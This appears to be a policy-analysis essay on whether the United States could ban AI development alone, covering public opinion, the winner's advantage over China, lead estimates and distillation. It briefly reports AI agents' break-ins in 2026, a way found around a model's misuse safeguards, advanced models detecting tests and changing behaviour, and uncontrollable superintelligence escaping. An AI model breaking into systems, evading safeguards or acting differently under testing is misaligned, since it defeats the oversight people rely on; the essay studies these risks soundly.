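People oppose data centres mostly for reasons that have little to do with loss of control. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). In the New York Times and Siena poll, only 18% said their main concern about data centres was a general distrust or dislike of AI.

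Companies and governments can remove many of these objections without slowing AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. This suggests a company could win some people over by paying for its own power. Jon Husted, an Ohio senator and early supporter of data centres, proposed requiring operators to do this, but he still lost his seat.

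Fear of unemployment is more directly about AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But a legislature could respond by taxing automation or protecting particular jobs, and laboratories could keep developing more capable systems under either policy.

Even a national ban on new data centres might not prevent dangerous AI. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour run ControlAI, a group that wants superintelligence banned worldwide, but they oppose a data-centre ban in the United States alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that companies would put the money and staff into better algorithms, keep using their existing data centres, or build new ones abroad. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has fallen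 from about $43,000 to about $73. If efficiency keeps improving like that, a fixed stock of chips could eventually produce systems much more dangerous than today's.

A construction ban would not stop AI development for good, but it could slow it. Birnbaum reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which they would probably not do if their existing data centres were enough. Scattered local bans have a much weaker effect, because a company rejected by one county can apply to another.

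Leahy and Alfour think a country should ban superintelligence even if it has to act alone, because a system that nobody can control would threaten the country that built it. They object to giving up computing power and today's AI, which have military and economic uses. But the public has been most successful at restricting these, and has so far had no success against superintelligence.

### Would an accident change this?

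The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 did not change public opinion much. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of respondents in March and 53% in late September thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Opposition to local data centres rose from 65% to 72%, but higher power prices could explain that just as well.

Politicians reacted more than the public did. Sanders's office cited the incidents as a reason for the superintelligence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. In response to the incidents, Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures.

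These incidents did little damage, so we can't infer much from them about how people would react to an AI accident that killed thousands. Such an accident would make AI a top concern for voters, at least for a while, and legislators would already have a ban drafted. Reactor accidents turned some countries against nuclear power in this way. How far the reaction went would depend on who or what people blamed. In the September poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, voters might demand tighter control over who can use AI rather than a ban on developing it.

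A serious cyberattack could make a ban less likely. It would show officials that AI can be used as a weapon, and they might conclude that the country needs better AI to defend itself. The Free Beacon already argues this, pointing out that Chinese hackers have used AI against Taiwanese government websites. An accident is most likely to produce a domestic-only ban if it frightens the public without showing the military that AI is powerful. For example, an AI system that ran hospitals badly and killed patients would not demonstrate an ability that other countries would want.

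### Opposition without competitive elections

In a one-party state such as China, people who oppose AI cannot vote the government out. They can complain, petition or protest, and officials may give way to avoid unrest, but the government can also censor its critics and carry on. When it does give way, it may only move the project elsewhere. In 2007 residents of Xiamen marched against a planned chemical plant, and the authorities built it in a neighbouring city instead. A campaign against data centres could easily end the same way.

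China may also have less public opposition to begin with. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country Ipsos survey, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Surveys measure opinion less reliably where criticizing the government is risky, but if the difference is real, the threshold for a backlash differs between countries. The American public could reach its threshold years before the Chinese public does, and a ban driven by American voters would then have no counterpart in China.

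A ban in China would more likely start with the leadership than with the public. If senior officials decided that AI threatened the Communist Party's hold on power, they could close laboratories without waiting for an election or persuading a legislature. They could also reopen them just as quickly, and other governments would get less warning than a public debate in Congress would give them.

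## What does a country lose if its rival gets there first?

If American voters won a ban and China carried on, how much the United States lost would depend on what China gained by developing advanced AI first. Above the security threshold, a country can become less safe even if nothing changes at home, because its safety depends on how strong its rivals are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the premise that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each tries to preserve its relative power.

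The winner's advantage is how much worse off a state is if its rival safely develops the decisive AI first, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (it loses everything at stake). A government that expects a figure near 0 can stop alone without expecting to lose much to its rival. One that expects a figure near 1 will see a domestic-only ban as surrender, and even a serious risk of accidents at home may not persuade it to stop. Ruthenis assumed a large advantage when he argued that the security threshold usually rules out stopping alone.

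### The case for a large advantage

AI agents that can do skilled work let a country turn money into labour. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a country's economic power to depend less on its population and more on how capable its AI is and how many advanced chips are available to run it.

These gains would compound if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a country that automated its research six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress in that time. The researchers think such a lead could last for years, or indefinitely.

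A rival that got there first could use its lead to develop weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power, water and communications would let its owner subdue most opponents. Much better drones might do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance", because the victim could still threaten nuclear retaliation.

At worst, the losing country's nuclear weapons would stop protecting it. A nuclear-armed state is normally safe from conquest because some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack and could destroy the attacker's cities. An attacker might use AI to find the state's submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them all at once, or to run a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a strategic monopoly, and compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

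Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the essay for the claim that a country with sole possession of powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. The paper discusses what would happen if the United States had this power and its adversaries feared it. An American government that stopped AI development alone would fear the same of China.

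If losing is that bad, officials may accept enormous risks to avoid it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to accept at least a 10% chance of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton thought the first atomic bomb test should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

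Hendrycks and colleagues mean this as a warning, and they want the risk kept close to Compton's limit. But they reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They would rather have states deter one another's most dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them.

Some opponents of restrictions make an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) apply the standard objection to any new limit on American AI, because they think American security depends on technological dominance in general. This is a reason to expect some loss from a ban, but it doesn't show that the loss would be close to total.

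### The case for a smaller or shorter one

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lost the race. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only by making a disarming first strike possible or by providing a nearly perfect defence. He considers both unlikely.

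A first strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps must go right, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps to work, and each was 99.9% reliable, it would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender can lower the odds further by using decoys or by moving its weapons at random, since even a superintelligence couldn't predict random choices made in secret.

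A missile shield has to cope with weapons that change course in flight and with weapons that are not missiles. Fearon suggests that a worried state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. He notes that Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon argues that even a state without advanced AI would have many such countermeasures. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its power, has not forced it to give them up. By this reasoning, the United States could stop developing AI, fall far behind China, and still be safe from conquest.

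The country could still lose a good deal. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a rival take territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital. Better targeting, for example, might let China disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that a side that could find every flaw in its own networks while disabling its opponent's would have much stronger conventional forces, at least in the short run. He suggests that defenders could respond by, among other things, using the same AI, but a country with a ban might not have it.

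Countries would lose different things if a rival got there first. The United States might lose influence in Asia and the ability to protect some of its partners. A country with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf could lose its independence.

The advantage might also be brief. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite an argument two of them made in 2025 that espionage could quickly erase a leader's advantage. A trained model is a set of files, and a spy can copy them without paying for the research. Companies can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that in September 2026 American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies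 of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American systems.

The option of copying a rival's model is less reassuring for a country that has stopped developing AI. It could steal a Chinese model, but if the model was dangerous, running it would defeat the purpose of the ban. It would also need engineers and computers to use the model, and after a few years of a ban it might have fewer of both.

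Others doubt that being first matters much. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, compare AI to electricity and argue that the countries that spread it widely and safely through their industries will gain most, whoever invents it. They point out that China is on course to produce about 45% of the world's manufacturing output by 2030, a share that no lead in AI models would change quickly. Fearon makes a similar point about war. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until a country has built the factories and trained the troops, so the greatest military gains may go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best.

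If adoption matters most, a country could ban the development of more capable systems and still get much of the benefit by making better use of the AI it already has. But this would work only while the rival's newer models were not much better. If they were far better, the country's factories would eventually lose to the rival's, even if they had better access to the older models than the rival's factories had to the new ones.

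### Which assumptions divide the two sides

They disagree most about speed. Countermeasures, espionage and new factories all take time, which the loser may not have if automated research packs a decade of progress into a year. Fearon says his argument doesn't depend much on when superintelligence arrives, but he admits his confidence about conventional war depends on defenders having time to adapt.

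Fearon also disagrees with Rendall and colleagues about how far intelligence can overcome practical obstacles. He assumes that even a superintelligence would lack information, depend on unreliable hardware and have to work through large organisations. He can think of no defence against one that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry by then. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to assume that the winner would have no advantage, but it doesn't show that the advantage would be total.

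Patell and Guest take a middle position. They say it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage is possible, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. That is hard when one surviving submarine can destroy several cities. But they think foreign governments might fear such an advantage enough to attack first, even if it turned out to be impossible.

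This fear makes staying in the race a security risk too. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A rival might make similar plans against a country close to superintelligence, but it would have no such motive if that country had verifiably stopped. Officials therefore overstate the case against a ban if they count only what their country would lose by stopping.

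### What American leaders said in September 2026

Leading American officials spoke as if the winner's advantage would be nearly total. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the government's relationship with China on AI, said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg reported that he also suggested America's large defence budget would not protect it in that case. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him rejecting a halt: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

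Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days later, and President Trump rejected it the next day. Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Johnson did want some safety measures and proposed a meeting with industry leaders to work them out.

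None of them explained in these remarks how China would turn better AI into victory, or why American nuclear weapons wouldn't deter it. Bloomberg thought Bessent was addressing Americans who objected to data centres near their homes, so he may have had political reasons to exaggerate. Although the statements are good evidence that this administration would strongly resist a domestic-only ban, they are weak evidence about the size of the winner's advantage.

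Trump also called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about a different kind of official, one who would knowingly risk losing control of AI because defeat seemed worse. Someone who dismisses the danger, as Trump did, sees little downside to racing, so even a modest advantage for the winner justifies it. Evidence that the danger was real might therefore change such a person's policy without changing their beliefs about China.

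Some Democrats wanted to slow down despite the competition. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called for immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna for a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. David Sacks told the AI companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He objected to government rules, even though a company that stopped voluntarily would lose just as much ground to China as one that stopped because of a law.

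### When security led to restrictions

Three months earlier, the same administration had taken two of the most advanced American models off the market for security reasons. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and even the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

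Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use, is very good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 adds safeguards meant to stop the public from using it for this. Officials believed someone had found a way around those safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the method. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

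The legal tool was an export control, a rule that restricts what foreigners may receive. The US government had used such controls on chips for years, but this was the first known case involving a particular AI model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The department eased the rules for Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return for the lifted controls, Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

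The order restricted access to finished models but did not ban development. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and its American staff could legally have kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to build successor models.

A longer order might have slowed development anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and argue that the order locked most engineers out of their own best models. Their claim about the lockout is probably too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, but a company that lost even a third of its researchers for a year would fall behind.

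The order also shows how a restriction meant to protect security can help a rival. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download, and promoted it as free of border restrictions. Z.ai must have been working on the model before the order, but Anthropic's shutdown gave it a strong selling point. Graylin and Rosenwasser think foreign governments and businesses learned from the episode that they could lose access to American AI without warning.

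Officials saw no conflict between restricting models and racing China. While the export controls were in force, Bessent said America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government's review had helped to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

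### Why the security threshold is a range

AI probably affects security in stages, although Ruthenis treated the security threshold as a single level. Cyberattack comes first, and by June 2026 American officials considered the risk serious enough to justify withdrawing a commercial product. Effects on conventional war should take longer, because armies need new equipment and training. The ability to neutralize another country's nuclear deterrent would come last, if at all.

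A ban at home becomes riskier with each stage. A country that stopped after the first stage would have to spend heavily on defending its networks, but if it had nuclear weapons, it would probably remain independent. Stopping would be far more dangerous if the rival were close to a strategic monopoly.

A government that has passed the threshold does not always choose to go faster. The same security concerns also led Washington to block exports, hold back models and talk to its rival. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent, a week after ruling out a pause, said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. These policies aim to keep dangerous AI away from others or to restrain both countries together, and a domestic-only ban would do neither. Security officials would need a further reason to support such a ban, such as evidence that the rival would gain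 little, would lose control of what it built, or could not get much further without American models to learn from.

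## Would the rival keep racing and pull ahead?

If American companies stopped developing AI, Chinese companies would probably carry on and overtake them, as officials who reject a ban assume. But this could take longer than the size of the American lead suggests, because Chinese companies have relied heavily on American chips, methods and models, and China's government may not be trying to build superintelligence.

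### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing. The states that raced to build nuclear weapons kept their work secret and controlled the technology tightly, whereas most Chinese AI companies publish their best models. Chinese leaders also don't talk in public as if they were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when officials fear a foreign competitor.

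Beijing's stated goals are mostly economic. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that Beijing's targets for 2030 are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of extra value in other industries. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military.

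China's policy on imported chips also suggests it isn't in a hurry. The US government has approved sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has effectively blocked imports so that its companies will buy domestic chips. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would want every chip it could get, while one preparing for a longer contest might accept slower progress now to build its own chip industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes this as a "fast follow" strategy, in which China would take about ten years to catch up in chips, stay one or two years behind in models until then, and try to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missiles sooner than the Americans.

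Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the launch of ChatGPT convinced Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, that AGI was a good bet. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), replied that it "won't take that long". The government may be becoming more ambitious too. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, sees signs of a harder push for AGI in China's latest five-year plan.

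China's major technology companies are increasing their spending fast, but from a low base. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a projection that they would invest about $102 billion in 2026, less than a seventh of the $764 billion expected from American ones. Some analysts put the growth rate above 80% in China and at about 76% in the United States, so China isn't closing this gap quickly.

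China could have a secret state project that none of this evidence would reveal. However, the project would need large numbers of advanced chips, and Tencent and Alibaba already complain that they don't have enough.

Even if Beijing isn't racing, Chinese companies would probably keep developing AI after an American ban. Mint notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money. They may also be careless about misuse. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese developers were releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against it. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in making that complaint.

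### Would the Communist Party stop by itself?

Chinese leaders might close China's AI labs to protect the Communist Party's hold on power, even without a treaty or American pressure. If they did so before the labs built the most dangerous systems, an American ban would be much less risky.

The Party would first have to believe in the danger. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, or they wouldn't be so relaxed about an American lead of one or two years. If so, their disbelief keeps them from racing, but it also leaves them with no reason to stop developing AI. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it. Evidence from tests may also mislead them, because advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. The Party might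 therefore close a laboratory whose AI disobeyed but not one whose AI only seemed obedient.

An American ban might help persuade Beijing, since a country is unlikely to give up its most valuable new industry as a bluff. But some Chinese commentators already think American talk of restraint is a trick. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, relays interviews by the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In one, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says American companies talk about slowing down to put pressure on China, and predicts that none will do it. A real halt would prove that prediction wrong, but Ma could still call it containment if Washington kept its chip controls, as it very probably would.

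### How far ahead is the United States?

ChinaTalk combined several earlier estimates to work out how much a slowdown would shrink the American lead. For the size of the lead, it used Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk added about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

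Other estimates from 2026 are slightly lower. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download) four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Hindustan Times gives a range of three to six months.

Stanford University's AI Index reports a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, which some people cite to make the lead sound much smaller. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The figure measures which answers people like, not how long the weaker model's developer would need to catch up.

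The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The lead is smaller in practice, and the institute's explanation is that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 months, or half.

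The computing advantage is uncertain. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that America has only five times China's computing power, and expects China to stay three to six months behind. The share recovered is also uncertain, because Chinese companies might be better at getting results from few chips. ChinaTalk doubts this because, as Epoch AI argues, finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and companies with more chips can run more of them.

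### Why slowing the leader slows the follower

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for what China gains by following closely. In a cycling race, a rider just behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with much less effort. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

Distillation is probably the most valuable kind of drafting, because it lets a company copy the results of reinforcement learning and related techniques with much less computing power. American companies now use more than half their computing power on these techniques, in which a model improves by trial and error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the computing power a company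 needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

A follower has other ways to save money. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments far more cheaply. It can also steal secrets, read about promising techniques, or learn from the leader's success that an idea works. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months. If the leader slowed down, the follower would have fewer new models to copy and would have to pay for more of its own failed experiments.

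Some doubt that China depends on this help. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distillation gives a model a useful start but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar point in testimony to Congress, citing Chinese research that American experts recognise as original.

Events in late 2026 partly tested this question. American companies began hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users, and Anthropic said early evidence suggested that this had cut the amount of data collected by distillers by 90–99%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai then missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, according to an anonymous source. Z.ai still released a smaller model,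 GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models several times its size.

The United States also tightened its chip rules in November, which makes it harder to tell how much of the delay is due to the safeguards. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says blocking distillation mainly affects updates between major releases, while losing overseas computing power would hurt the training of the flagship models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

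### Limits on inputs and delays in release

ChinaTalk considered what the United States would lose by limiting inputs, such as computing power or automated AI research, or by delaying releases. Limiting inputs would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

If a 16-fold advantage in computing power produces a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds a little over three months. By this rough calculation, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of that expected lead. Giving up three quarters would shorten it by about six and a half months.

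The loss from limiting automated research is harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects AI to speed up AI research much more in the next few years, which would help companies with the most computing power pull further ahead. The United States would give up an advantage that had only begun to grow.

Delaying the release of models would probably set a country back less than banning their development. Suppose Chinese companies gain about six months by learning from American models, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

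This conclusion doesn't extend to a domestic-only ban. Both policies let American companies keep developing better models, so China would have to catch up with models that were still improving, and the Americans could speed up again if China came too close. A country that stops completely can't prevent its rival from closing the gap.

### How long would the lead last after a full stop?

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is seven months ahead when it stops, and that China then advances at half its former pace because it no longer has a leader to learn from. China would need 14 months to catch up. A lead of L months lasts L/p months, where p is the rival's new pace as a fraction of its old one. The table shows how long different leads would last.

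| Lead at the start of the ban | Rival keeps its pace | Rival at half pace | Rival at a quarter of its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If the leader slows to a fraction s of its old pace instead of stopping, and the rival moves at a fraction p of that same pace, a lead of L months lasts L/(p − s) months. If China moved at half the United States' old pace and the United States at a quarter of it, a seven-month lead would last 28 months. If both moved at the same speed, the lead would last indefinitely.

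A reasonable guess is that Chinese companies would advance at half their normal pace in the first year of an American ban. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. Epoch AI's figure of seven months measures the first, but what the leader would lose through a ban depends on the second. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 months behind without distillation. They would therefore need about 13 months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, which is just over half the normal pace. They might be faster, because they would keep what they had already learned from American models.

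After that, China would probably speed up again, because losing American help would be a one-time setback and wouldn't permanently halve its pace. Its computing power would still grow. The Institute for Progress forecasts that China's total will rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Even without the computing power it rents abroad, the total would grow by about two thirds, from 3.6 million to 6 million.

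Some Chinese executives doubt that their companies are ready to lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the Americans and would make it difficult to overtake them. But he was talking about competitors that keep developing AI. If a country stopped for good, a rival making its own advances would eventually overtake it, even if those advances came slowly.

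The crackdown on distillation complicates the estimate. If it works, Chinese companies will be getting less American help when a ban begins, so the ban will slow them less. But if the crackdown has had time to take effect, the United States will also start with a longer lead.

### A smaller lead leaves less room to stop later

A country that stops early may use up time it will need later. A pause is probably most useful when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the systems they are worried about. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead at that point to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues quote this as an argument for racing, which they reject.

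Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and stops for six months. If China advances at half pace, the lead falls to four months. If China keeps its full pace, the lead falls to one month. With a smaller lead, the US government would find it much harder to stop again if it discovered a serious danger a year later. American companies might also cut corners on safety because a competitor was so close.

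America's lead might recover after a short ban, because it comes largely from American companies' greater computing power, and they would still have their chips when the ban ended. But investors would have to keep paying for data centres while nobody could train new models in them. They might do so during a fixed six-month pause, but would be unlikely to during a ban with no end date.

Stopping could also relieve pressure on China, which would no longer have a competitor to beat and could be more careful. It might even stop too. But a government would be taking a large risk if it relied on either outcome, especially when unprofitable Chinese companies need new models to stay in business.

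### Would AI work move abroad?

A ban would give American AI companies and their staff a strong reason to leave. Qian argues that talent matters little for a slowdown, because researchers want to work in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. They stay partly because American companies have more computing power, do the most advanced work and pay roughly eight times as much as Chinese companies.

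A full ban would remove most of these attractions. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States, and some would probably return to China if they could no longer do this work in America. Others might move to Britain, France or the Gulf, and a third country could then take America's place in the race.

AI work can move abroad even more easily than the people who do it. Chinese companies already train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and Mint reports that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power. American companies could do the same unless the ban also covered what they did abroad. A company that also moved its headquarters and staff would be harder for the US government to regulate, though the government could still try to cut off its supply of American chips.

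The idle chips in American data centres could be a bigger problem. Their owners would want to sell them or rent them out, and a sixteenth of the top American laboratories' computing power would be enough to double what Chinese laboratories have. On the earlier estimate, that doubling would be worth about three months of progress.

Existing export controls would stop some of this. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires certain overseas data centres to get a licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. If Congress banned AI development at home, it would have to keep such rules and enforce them against American companies with billions of dollars' worth of unused chips.

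## Would a rival's AI disaster stay within its borders?

A country that stops AI development alone can let its rival's reckless project fail only if the damage stays within the rival's borders. Ruthenis assumed that it would in every AI disaster below the spillover threshold, C, and that it would cross the border in every disaster above it. C probably differs for each kind of disaster, because a factory explosion and an engineered virus spread differently.

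### How far different disasters would reach

The table sorts possible AI disasters roughly by reach, starting with the most local.

| Disaster | What would carry the harm abroad | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial or military accident | Toxic smoke, polluted rivers, a stray missile | Distance, manual shutdown |
| Failure of one country's power, water or communications | Lost trade, refugees, shared power lines | Separate grids, stockpiles, other suppliers |
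| Financial contagion | Losses at banks and funds that lend across borders | Trading halts, emergency loans from central banks |
| Attack across networks | The internet, and software that many countries use | Quick repairs, isolated systems, backups |
| Spread of model copies | Downloads, theft, rented or hijacked computers | Closing data centres, checking who rents chips |
| Release of a pathogen | Travellers, animals, trade | Early detection, quarantine, vaccines |
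| War begun by error | Missiles, alliances | Human control over launches, hotlines |
| Superintelligence beyond anyone's control | Any of the above | Probably nothing, once it has escaped |

If an AI mismanaged a Chinese chemical plant or crashed a fleet of drones, nearly all the victims would be in China. Such accidents are the easiest to contain, but China would still have its AI industry afterwards. It would become much safer for another country to stop developing AI only if the disaster were bad enough to take China out of the race.

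A long failure of a rival's power grid might do most of its damage at home. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an attack on a grid could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace, and a country without reliable electricity can't run large data centres. If this happened in China, other countries would keep their own power but run short of Chinese goods. Foreign banks and investors would lose money there, and frightened lenders could spread the losses further, as they did in 2008 after American mortgages failed. Most countries would end up poorer but intact. Of the disasters in the table, a collapse of infrastructure is therefore the most plausible one that would cripple a rival and largely spare everyone else.

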